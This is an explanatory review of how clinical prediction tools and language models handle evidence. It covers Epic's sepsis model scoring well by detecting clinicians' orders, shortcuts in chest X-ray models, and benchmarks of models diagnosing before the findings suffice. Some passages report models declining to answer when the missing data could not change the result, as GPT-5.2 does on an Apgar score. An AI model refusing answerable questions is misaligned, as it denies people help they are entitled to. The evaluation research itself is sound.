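Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis model that Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital records software, released in 2018. The model scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

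Epic built its sepsis model in a way that tied predictions to clinicians' suspicions. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic took its sepsis cases from billing records and set the start of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so the model could score well by identifying patients clinicians were already treating.

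The first large external validation of Epic's sepsis model (a test on patients from places or periods not used to build the model) came from Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, where Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. An alert could have made a difference for patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not already given timely antibiotics, but the model flagged only 183 such patients, or 7% of the 2,552 with sepsis.

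Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then tested directly whether the model's predictions depended on clinicians' actions. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which predictions counted. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for sepsis) before the patient met those criteria. When only predictions made before any such order counted, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing.

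The model's dependence on clinicians explains part of the final drop, but earlier predictions are also harder to make and have less data behind them. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders. Its AUC also fell, but by less, from 0.60 to 0.51. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had studied the same model in different clinical workflows and reported benefits for patients. An alert could produce such benefits by speeding up treatment that someone has already begun to consider, so they would not show that the model finds sepsis before clinicians do.

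Epic released a second version in 2022. It instead uses a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Epic also replaced the billing codes with a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems.

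| Version | Study | Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Kamran and colleagues | Whole stay | 0.87 |
| First | Kamran and colleagues | Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| First | Kamran and colleagues | Before clinicians acted | 0.47 |
| First | Wong, Currey and colleagues | Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Second | Wong, Currey and colleagues | Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.82 to 0.92 |
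| Second | Wong, Currey and colleagues | Before clinicians acted | 0.80 to 0.90 |

The new version's AUC barely falls when only predictions made before clinicians acted are counted, so it fixes much of the worst fault. When it was right, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the health system. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the new version and more than 100 organisations still using the old one.

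The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another. A hospital that copied another's alert threshold could therefore miss many cases or get too many alerts, so each hospital has to test the tool on its own patients. Even at the right threshold, only 13 to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. This abstention, described above, left between 10 and 30% of sepsis cases without a usable score before the patient met the criteria.

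The new definition of sepsis still depends on what clinicians order. It counts a patient as infected only if someone ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis was missed are labeled as not having it. The recorded onset may also be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes from eight real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics seven hours before the recorded onset. Once a hospital uses the model, an alert can also prompt the orders that define a case, which makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, which suggests this effect was small.

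The strong results for the second version also depend on how researchers measure performance. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran it silently on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, without adjusting it to local patients. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, as most studies do. When they tested every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

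The first method overstates the model's performance partly because patients without sepsis had less time to set off a false alert. Their median stay was under five hours, compared with almost seven days for patients with sepsis. Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts after a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. The hourly results in the four-system study were better (0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window), possibly because those hospitals had adjusted the model to their own patients.

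### Shortcuts in images

An image model receives no test orders or antibiotic records, but the image can show the same information. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" therefore show a drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes the drain as a typical shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Medical devices are often easier to detect than the disease, and *RoentMod* (2025) notes that they can also affect a model's answer more than the disease does.

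Such a shortcut can score well in a test. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax, and 800 of those also show a drain. Of the other 9,000 X-rays, 90 show a drain. A network that detects only drains would have a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 99% and an AUC of about 0.90. But it would miss all 200 patients who have a pneumothorax and no drain, who are most likely to need the diagnosis.

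Models can also learn the wrong weights from marks left by equipment or by a hospital. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, differences in image resolution and hospital-specific markers among the causes. If one hospital in the training data sees far more pneumonia than another, anything that identifies the hospital helps to predict pneumonia. In effect, the network learns each hospital's pre-test probability and applies it as if it were a finding. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems and found that performance varied between systems.

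Changing the training images seems to help more than changing the network. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* cites a comparison of network designs across four public X-ray collections. No design in that comparison was consistently reliable on data from elsewhere, and the main cause of failure was the data. The program *RoentMod* edits real X-rays, for example by adding a disease to an otherwise unchanged picture. Training on a mixture of real and edited X-rays reduced the use of shortcuts and improved results, including on two collections outside the training data.

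### Which checks find which faults

External validation can reveal faults that differ between hospitals, but the AUC alone may miss them. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two image models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. The average AUC fell only slightly at Stanford and rose in Hanoi, perhaps because the labels there were more accurate. But at the thresholds set on NIH data, one model's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to 0.8% at Stanford, where it found one of 121 cases. The model still ranked X-rays with and without the condition well (an AUC above 0.82), but almost all its scores were below the threshold. A new threshold might fix this, but only if the hospital has checked how many cases the model finds.

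External validation cannot detect an error caused by a practice that every hospital shares. If hospitals everywhere send asthmatic patients with pneumonia to intensive care, asthma will predict survival in each new set of records, so the wrong weight will appear correct. Finding this kind of error requires a model whose weights people can read and someone who knows enough medicine to notice that the weight makes no sense.

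Reviewers can miss wrong weights even in a readable model. The asthma weight stood out because it pointed in the wrong direction, but a weight that pointed in the right direction and was twice as large as it should be would look normal. Large models also have too many weights to check in full. Caruana and colleagues' second readable model, which predicted hospital readmission within 30 days, used nearly 4,000 findings, and they examined only those that contributed most to its predictions for three patients.

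Image networks have no list of weights to read, so developers often supply saliency maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether these maps reveal mistakes. At Stanford, the better of the two models placed the map's brightest point within the diseased area for 58% of findings, while radiologists who marked a single point did so for 89%. The degree to which a map concentrated on the chest added almost nothing to the model's own confidence as a way to spot errors. For one model, answers with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at NIH but more likely to be right at the hospital in Hanoi.

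The model's confidence was a better but still weak warning sign. In Hanoi, 57% of the findings the model flagged were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half of its flags reduced that share to 42%, but also discarded some correct ones.

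## Do language models notice when findings are missing?

A language model works from a typed description, which may not show that a finding is missing, whereas a patient record at least has an empty field for it.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with an invented patient. A 41-year-old woman tells a symptom checker that she has had a headache since the day before. The pain was the worst of her life and peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase, but she doesn't say so and the model doesn't ask. Those details point to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The model suggests a tension headache or migraine, mentions a haemorrhage only after a further prompt, and recommends routine follow-up.

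To handle this patient safely, a model has to recognise that information is missing, ask how the pain began, and withhold its advice until it has the answer. These are separate skills, so a model may recognise the gap but ask an unhelpful question, or ask the right question but still reach a diagnosis too early.

### Silence is not a negative finding

Sivanathan and colleagues argue that language models tend to treat an unmentioned finding as absent rather than unknown. They attribute this to training, which first teaches a model to continue a text in the most probable way and then tunes it towards answers that people like. Neither stage penalises missing a haemorrhage more than ordering an unnecessary scan.

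This matters because a model can correctly identify the most probable diagnosis and still give bad advice. Suppose that 1% of people with a history as short as this woman's have a haemorrhage, and that sending someone with a haemorrhage home does 500 times as much harm as an unnecessary trip to hospital. Sending 100 people with such a history home would then do 500 units of harm, while sending them all to hospital would do 99. So the model should tell her to go to hospital or, better, ask how the pain began, even though she probably has an ordinary headache.

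The main evidence for the argument comes from simulated consultations. In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) generated 1,000 written conversations between a doctor and a patient, spread evenly over 33 causes of headache and facial pain. The conversations covered from eight findings to the full 40. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini read each conversation, listed possible diagnoses, and advised on tests and on how soon a clinician should see the patient.

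| | GPT-5.2, all findings | GPT-5.2, 20% of findings | GPT-5-mini, all findings | GPT-5-mini, 20% of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 5.28 | 5.27 | 5.42 | 5.26 |
| Declined to decide about a test | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Emergencies given routine follow-up or self-care | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |

When given all the findings, GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis in its list 97.5% of the time, so it had the medical knowledge. When given only a fifth of the findings, neither model listed more possibilities, and both gave unsafe advice in roughly half of the emergencies. GPT-5.2 also gave unsafe advice more often in emergencies involving women (23.5%) than in those involving men (7.3%).

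Auger and Scott also report that when a conversation included no more than 40% of the findings, both models advised against a lumbar puncture in every haemorrhage case that called for one, even when they had listed haemorrhage as a possibility. A lumbar puncture draws fluid from around the spine, which can reveal the bleeding. Only about 30 of the 1,000 conversations concerned a haemorrhage, so this result covers a dozen cases at most.

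The models could not ask questions because the conversations were already finished. They could decline to decide about a test, but they had to choose one of four options for urgency. One of these, "within 48 hours", counted as safe, so the format did not force the models to give unsafe advice. A bigger limitation is that Auger and Scott did not give clinicians the same conversations. They write that clinicians become more cautious when a history is sparse, but it is unclear how many of these emergencies a doctor would have missed with eight findings.

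### Missing findings that cannot change the answer

Sometimes the answer is clear even though a finding is missing. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when this is so, using 16 scoring systems that doctors apply by fixed rules. One, CHADS2, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and 2 points for an earlier stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

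A 65-year-old man who has had a stroke scores at least 2, so he is at high risk whatever the other items are. If the description gives only his age, his score could be anything from 0 to 5, and the right response is "unable to determine". The same check works for every scoring system in the benchmark. If the lowest and highest totals that the missing items allow fall on the same side of the threshold, the answer is settled.

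The benchmark has 94 written cases, and each model was tested only on the cases whose scoring rules it had already explained correctly. When no item was missing, every model was right at least 93% of the time. The table shows the share of correct responses when items were missing, with a plain prompt and with a cautious one. The cautious prompt told the model to think step by step and to choose "unable to determine" if it was unsure.

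| Model | Answer open, plain prompt | Answer open, cautious prompt | Answer settled, plain prompt | Answer settled, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 57% | 85% | 85% |
| o3-pro | 34% | 47% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 70% | 82% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57% | 77% | 93% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 86% | 81% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32% | 43% | 89% | 89% |
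| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 69% | 80% | 72% |

The models did much worse when the answer was open-ended. A physician examined the 125 wrong answers the models gave when reasoning step by step without the extra warning. In 102 of them (82%), the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing item. For example, Gemini 3 Pro was asked whether a man's pancreatitis was severe, which requires three points out of eight. Four items were normal and four were missing. Gemini noted the missing results, judged three of the four unlikely to be abnormal, and answered that the case was not severe.

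Gemini was probably right about the patient, but the format did not allow the answer "probably not". That answer would be useful in a hospital, as long as someone still ordered the four tests.

The models also made the opposite mistake, declining to answer when the missing finding could not change the answer. GPT-5.2 had to say whether a newborn's Apgar score, a quick check of a baby's condition, was normal, which means at least 7. It declined because one of the five items was missing, even though the other four already added up to 7 and the missing one could not lower the total.

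Reducing premature answers doesn't seem to inevitably increase needless abstentions, although Watanabe and colleagues conclude that it does. They cite a moderate negative correlation (−0.45) between accuracy on open cases and accuracy on settled ones across all models and prompts. But in six of their eight models, the cautious prompt improved accuracy on open cases without lowering it on settled ones. Each percentage comes from only 21 to 32 cases, so the study could have missed a small drop.

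### Exam questions with no right answer

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested abstention with multiple-choice questions from MedQA (American licensing exams) and AfriMed-QA (African medical schools), deleting the correct option from half of them. The models could abstain, and should have when the correct option was missing. The models also answered 861 health questions from HealthBench, a collection of conversations for which physicians wrote the marking criteria, and 191 questions that physicians had designed to provoke unsafe answers. The table gives the share of inappropriate answers with a plain prompt and with a safety prompt.

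| Model | MedQA, correct option deleted | HealthBench questions | Provocative questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

For the multiple-choice questions, the safety prompt told the model to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. For the HealthBench and provocative questions, it told the model to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to admit uncertainty if it lacked the information to give specific advice. Grok 3 improved most on the multiple-choice questions, but it also got fewer of the intact questions right. The other four models' accuracy on intact questions fell by only about one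 percentage point on average. The safety prompt did not make the models needlessly cautious on HealthBench questions that gave enough information, where they asked for clarification or urged the patient to seek care about 3.5% of the time with either prompt.

The deleted-option test measures little about how models handle missing findings, because the description of the patient is complete and the model only has to detect that none of the listed answers fits. A high score for inappropriate answers shows that a model tends not to leave questions blank, which may come from exam-style training as much as from poor judgement about patients.

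The HealthBench questions are closer to clinical practice, and 361 of them lacked information that physicians considered necessary. The models answered too soon in 73 to 96% of cases when such a question sounded harmless, but in only 5 to 36% when it sounded urgent. Handler and colleagues suggest that models learn warning signs from their training because these are explicit in the text, while noticing missing information is a different ability.

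Part of the gap may come from how the answers were marked. A model failed a harmless-sounding question if it answered without asking for clarification. It failed an urgent one if it gave advice without directing the patient to proper care, so it could pass by telling the patient to go to hospital without asking about the missing finding. The plain prompt also asked for a "clear, direct" response, which discourages questions. When one patient complained of trembling hands and gave no context, Grok 3 listed possible causes, gave some interim advice and recommended follow-up care. Its answer scored 0.08 out of a maximum of 1 on the physicians' criteria, though many patients would find it reasonable.

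The graders were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were also among the models tested. They agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but two models can miss the same errors.

### Asking for the right finding

Some missing findings reduce diagnostic accuracy much more than others. In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) removed one category of findings at a time from 469 written cases before asking Llama 3.3 70B for a diagnosis. Removing laboratory results lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, and removing imaging lowered it by 16.6. Removing symptoms and removing examination findings each lowered it by about 7 points. Removing all six categories at once, including past illnesses and social history, lowered it by about 29 points. These figures depend on the cases, many of which come from exams and journal quizzes, where the decisive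 clue is often a test result.

OncoRounds tests whether models request the findings they need. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) built it from 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case has three rounds: a first visit, the first week in hospital, and the planning of long-term treatment. In each round the model can request one item at a time, such as a blood count or a biopsy, until it commits to a diagnosis and a treatment plan. They tested 32 models from 12 developers, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen, Grok, Kimi and Llama.

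Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, at 68.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B scored lowest, at 40.2%. Models that obtained more of the available information tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69). This doesn't prove that asking for more information makes a model more accurate, since a model with better medical knowledge probably both asks for more and interprets it better.

In the first two rounds the models obtained about 57% of the available information, but in the last round they obtained 26%, after an average of fewer than two requests. Many therefore never obtained the genetic results that determine which treatment a patient should get. Braitsch and colleagues think one reason may be the length of the conversation by that stage, because language models use information less reliably as a text gets longer. Another may be that models train mostly on complete cases, which give them little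 practice at requesting information.

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the missing findings cause the errors. The main experiment used 181 cases that DeepSeek V3.2 had diagnosed correctly when given the full case. The model then started again with only the patient's initial complaint and requested findings one by one. It diagnosed 33.1% of cases correctly after three requests and 52.5% after twelve.

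Ling also let the model read each completed case, without the diagnosis, and pick out the most useful findings. A fresh run given only the top three diagnosed 73.5% of cases correctly. This comparison is unfair to the model that had to ask for findings, because a finding is much easier to recognise as important once its result is known. Ling accepts that no doctor or program could choose tests that way. But the requests were poor even without this comparison. A quarter repeated something the model already knew, and another 16% asked for something the case did not contain. Having the model choose requests from a list instead of writing its own made no difference.

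After the model reached a wrong diagnosis, Ling gave it either the most useful finding it had not requested or another finding from the same case. In the 33 cases that allowed a full comparison, the useful finding corrected the diagnosis 39 percentage points more often than the other finding did. So in many of these cases the model could interpret the finding but had not requested it. On a smaller set of 59 cases, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 showed a gap in the same direction as DeepSeek, although for one of the four models the gap could be due to chance.

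### Withholding the diagnosis

A model that commits to a diagnosis too early can still correct it when new findings arrive. In OncoRounds, 212 of the 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete (66%) were still wrong or incomplete in the last round. Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

The scoring partly explains this persistence. The last round required the exact subtype of the cancer, so an answer that had changed from a wrong diagnosis to the right disease could still count as incomplete. For the same reason, half of the initially correct diagnoses were no longer fully correct at the end. In one leukaemia case, 26 of the 29 models that started with a correct diagnosis later failed to give the full classification.

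The models' written reasoning showed little sign of these failures. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reasoning of 17 models on a scale designed for doctors' notes, and 91% of the samples reached the threshold for high quality. Yet the average overall score for all 32 models was only 56%. GPT-5 Mini graded the diagnoses and treatment plans. It agreed well with a specialist on a large sample, but it was also one of the 32 models being tested.

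In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested newer models and treated asking for another finding and passing the case to a clinician as separate choices. They revealed a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the findings in each of 50 synthetic cases, which gave 200 descriptions. For each description, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B had to diagnose, ask or defer without being told how much was missing.

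At least two of the models chose differently in 137 of the 200 descriptions. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the findings. Qwen requested more findings in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of them, and still did so in 50% when it had them all. A clinic that switched from one model to another would therefore get a very different tool. Nobody had established the right choice for each description, so the results cannot show which model diagnosed too readily or requested more findings too often. The comparison is also imperfect because Yang and Wu turned off GPT's extended reasoning and left the other two models at their default settings.

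The researchers checked whether Qwen's questions were useful. In 105 cases, Qwen picked one question from a list of questions the patient record could answer, and the researchers compared the result with that of a question picked at random.

| After one extra finding | Qwen's own question | Random question |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Gave a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
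| Share of diagnoses given that were correct | 64.8% | 66.7% |

Qwen gave a diagnosis more often after asking its own question, but the diagnoses it gave were no more accurate. The increases in diagnoses and in correct diagnoses could both be due to chance. If the pattern is real, asking a question makes the model more likely to give a diagnosis without making it better at detecting when it has enough information.

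Letting Qwen ask also meant that it missed some diagnoses it had otherwise got right. When it could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. With the option to ask or defer, it avoided 14 of those errors but lost 43 of the correct diagnoses. It also made some new diagnoses, both correct and wrong, and its overall rate of wrong diagnoses hardly changed.

### Better questions and better training

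Telling a model to ask questions does not reliably help. Sivanathan and colleagues cite one test in which this instruction lowered accuracy by as much as 11.3%. They also cite a randomised study of 13,917 people, in which models that interviewed users systematically before diagnosing did better than models that let users lead the conversation. The choice of questions therefore seems to matter more than the instruction to ask.

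The MedClarify system prompts a language model for a list of possible diagnoses, a confidence in each, and several questions that might distinguish between them. It estimates how much each question would reduce the uncertainty, asks the one with the largest estimated reduction, and updates the confidences by Bayes' rule. It repeats this process until the confidence in one diagnosis is high enough.

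Information theory measures this uncertainty in bits. If pneumonia and a clot in the lung are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If 60% of patients with either disease would say yes to a question about cough, the answer would leave the odds unchanged, so the expected gain is zero. Suppose instead that 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those with a clot would say yes to another question. Either answer would make one disease 90% likely, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The expected gain is therefore 0.53 bits, and the system would ask this question first. MedClarify also counts closely related diseases as less distinct, so that it doesn't ask questions that only tell two kinds of pneumonia apart.

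With all categories of findings removed, MedClarify was 26.9 percentage points more accurate than a model that diagnosed without asking questions. Most of that gain came from asking questions, since a model that asked them without the calculation was only 5.7 points less accurate than MedClarify. The calculation helped more when a single important category was missing. On journal quiz cases without imaging results, questions asked without the calculation raised accuracy by about 1 point, while MedClarify's questions raised it by 24.

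MedClarify also improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The average mismatch was 37 percentage points with ordinary questions and 16 with MedClarify. Calibration matters because a system that withholds a diagnosis until its confidence is high will give one too early if that confidence is overstated.

The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. A newer model, GPT-5.1, gained less, with accuracy on one set of cases rising from 48.1% to 50.4%. The simulated patients gave clear answers, but real patients may be vague or contradict themselves. The calculation also ignores how dangerous each disease is. In the headache example, a question that separates migraine from tension headache could score higher than one about a haemorrhage with a 1% probability, even though the haemorrhage is the most important diagnosis to exclude. Developers could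 change this by giving more weight to dangerous diseases. Microsoft's diagnostic system, which orders its own tests, is another attempt to have the tool choose which findings to collect.

Training could also make models abstain more often. According to *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026), models answer unanswerable questions partly because the usual grading rewards guessing. If a correct answer gains a point and a wrong answer loses nothing, even a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores better on average than a blank. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and if it loses three points, only above 75%. Developers can set the penalty to match the harm that a wrong diagnosis would do. But if training rewards abstention too generously, the model can learn to refuse every question.

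## Do language models give each finding the right weight?

A language model can have every finding it needs and still weigh them wrongly. Testers measure this from outside the model by adding, removing, reordering or altering findings and watching how the diagnosis and its probability change.

### Removing findings in combination

Testing a model by deleting one finding at a time fails when findings overlap. If a case mentions both yellow skin and yellow eyes, deleting either may change nothing, because the other still indicates jaundice. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, therefore tested combinations. In each of 500 cases, they chose eight findings, showed five models every possible subset, and recorded how strongly each model favored a diagnosis over its closest rival.

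They measured this preference as a difference between logarithms of probabilities, so the change a finding causes works much like the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The joint effect of two findings is then:

- joint effect = preference with both − preference with only the first − preference with only the second + preference with neither

Suppose a model's preference for hepatitis is 0 with neither finding, 2 with yellow skin alone, 2 with yellow eyes alone and 2 with both. The joint effect is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, which correctly cancels the second finding's contribution, because both findings are signs of the same jaundice. If the preference rose to 4 with both, the model would be counting the jaundice twice.

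Most of the strong joint effects made medical sense. Five medical reviewers examined 130 of them and judged 11 invalid, all of which involved a finding the patient did not have. For instance, "no recent travel" raised support for an asthma attack and for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Testing findings one at a time would have exposed none of the 11, and testing them in pairs would have exposed four.

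A single finding can also carry a lot of weight. When Liao and colleagues deleted a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, one model's odds for that diagnosis against its closest rival fell by a factor of about 13,000 (a drop of 9.5 in natural log-odds). The diagnosis still ranked first, so anyone who checked only the answer would have missed the change. In another model, a smaller drop changed the answer. All five models were small and open-weight (anyone can download and run them), so larger ones may not make these errors.

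### When do the findings add up to a diagnosis?

In a consultation, findings arrive gradually, and a model has to judge when it has enough to make a diagnosis. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) test this with MedEVM, which they built from 1,050 published case reports. The model is given ten possible diagnoses, then one finding per turn, with an average of about 26 findings per case. After each finding, it either waits or submits a diagnosis, which ends the case. It cannot ask questions, so the test separates how it weighs findings from how it requests them.

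Each case has a sufficiency boundary, the first turn at which the findings so far fit only the correct diagnosis out of the ten options. A diagnosis before that turn counts as premature even if it is correct, and waiting at that turn or later counts as a delay.

One of the cases runs as follows.

| Turn | New finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | The patient is a 56-year-old Thai man |
| 2 | Hearing in his right ear has worsened gradually for a year |
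| 3 | Surgeons repaired that eardrum 21 years ago after a long infection, and his hearing was good afterwards |
| 4 | Part of the eardrum is drawn inwards |
| 5 | The rest of it is dull and thick |
| 6 | A hearing test shows that the ear conducts sound poorly |
| 7 | Surgeons open the middle ear and find clay-like material, thick brown fluid and debris |
| 8 | The small bones of the ear look intact |
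| 9 | Under the microscope, the material is a tangle of branched fungal threads |

The man has a ball of fungus in his middle ear. His hearing loss and the state of his eardrum also fit fluid behind the eardrum, which is another of the ten options. The findings don't distinguish the fungus ball from the other options until turn 9, so t* is 9. A model that submits "fungus ball" at turn 7 has guessed correctly, but MedEVM marks the answer as premature.

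Feng and colleagues also measured the probability the model gave each diagnosis at each turn, separately from what the model did. Their software copied the conversation, leaving the original unaffected, then began an answer on the model's behalf and read the probability that each of the ten option letters would come next. These probabilities show which diagnosis the model favours, but they need not match how often such patients have the disease. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* has the same warning in its subtitle: "next-word probability is not pre-test probability".

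The next table shows results for five of the nine models, first with reasoning mode off and then with it on. In reasoning mode, a model writes out its thinking before it answers.

| Model | Diagnosed before the boundary | Submitted diagnoses that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99% → 100% | 11% → 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% → 100% | 59% → 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50% → 100% | 55% → 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37% → 94% | 73% → 37% |
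| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25% → 97% | 71% → 29% |

Lack of medical knowledge explains little of this. In the runs that reached the boundary with reasoning off, the models gave the right diagnosis an average probability of 70 to 86%. In about a third of cases, though, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Kimi models went through all the findings without submitting a diagnosis.

Reasoning mode made early answers more common in all seven models that Feng and colleagues tested with it, and six of the seven became less accurate. The instructions may have contributed, because they described the task as "not a real clinical workup" and directed the model to answer once it could exclude the alternatives with adequate confidence. A model that reasons towards one option at the second or third finding may then treat that requirement as met.

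Three AI models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, set the boundaries by each marking the decisive turn in a case. Feng and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three agreed. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds checked 200 cases and accepted 94% of them by majority vote. The main pattern remains with two turns of leeway on either side of the boundary.

The selection probably favours cases that one late test settles, since the boundary falls at turn 21 on average. Doctors often have to treat before such a result arrives, so an early diagnosis is sometimes justified. In this test, though, only 10 to 47% of the premature diagnoses were right, depending on the model.

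### The order of the findings

Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood ratios, so the order in which findings arrive should not affect the final probability. Feng and colleagues changed only the order of the findings before the boundary, by shuffling them. Depending on the model, 29% to 53% of outcomes changed, meaning that the two runs gave different diagnoses or only one of them gave a diagnosis.

Much of this has little to do with how the models weigh findings, because a model that stops at turn 5 has seen different findings in the two runs and may reasonably reach different diagnoses. A fairer comparison uses pairs in which both runs reached the boundary, by which point the model has seen the same findings in each. In these pairs the probabilities were almost identical (an average difference of at most 0.044 on a scale that ends at 0.69), but 6 to 21% of outcomes differed in the eight models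 that often reached the boundary. The order of findings therefore had little effect on the probabilities the models gave, but more on when they answered and what they submitted.

Some of the remaining difference may just be instability. When Feng and colleagues kept the order but gave the ten diagnoses different letters, 10 to 29% of outcomes changed.

In the study of how models request findings, Ling also reports a different kind of large order effect. The model picked up to six findings from the completed case, then received them one at a time and gave a diagnosis after each. Average accuracy over these six stages was 70% with the best finding first and 44% with the order reversed. The average includes the early stages, when the model given the reversed order had not yet received the best findings. The gap therefore shows how much accuracy falls when a decisive finding arrives late, and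 is little evidence of whether a model weighs the same complete set differently when the order changes.

### Misleading findings

A finding that points to the wrong disease should raise that disease's probability only until later evidence lowers it. For 318 of the MedEVM cases, Feng and colleagues wrote two invented findings that favoured the same wrong diagnosis, one weakly and one strongly. They inserted each at the same point in the case and compared the effects.

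In the ear case, the strong version is a pressure test result suggesting fluid behind the eardrum, inserted just before the microscope result. The test result deserves little weight because the surgeons have already seen fluid there, and it doesn't explain the fungal threads found under the microscope. The inserted sentence also includes the interpretation that the result supports a build-up of fluid from poor ventilation, so part of the measured effect may come from that interpretation.

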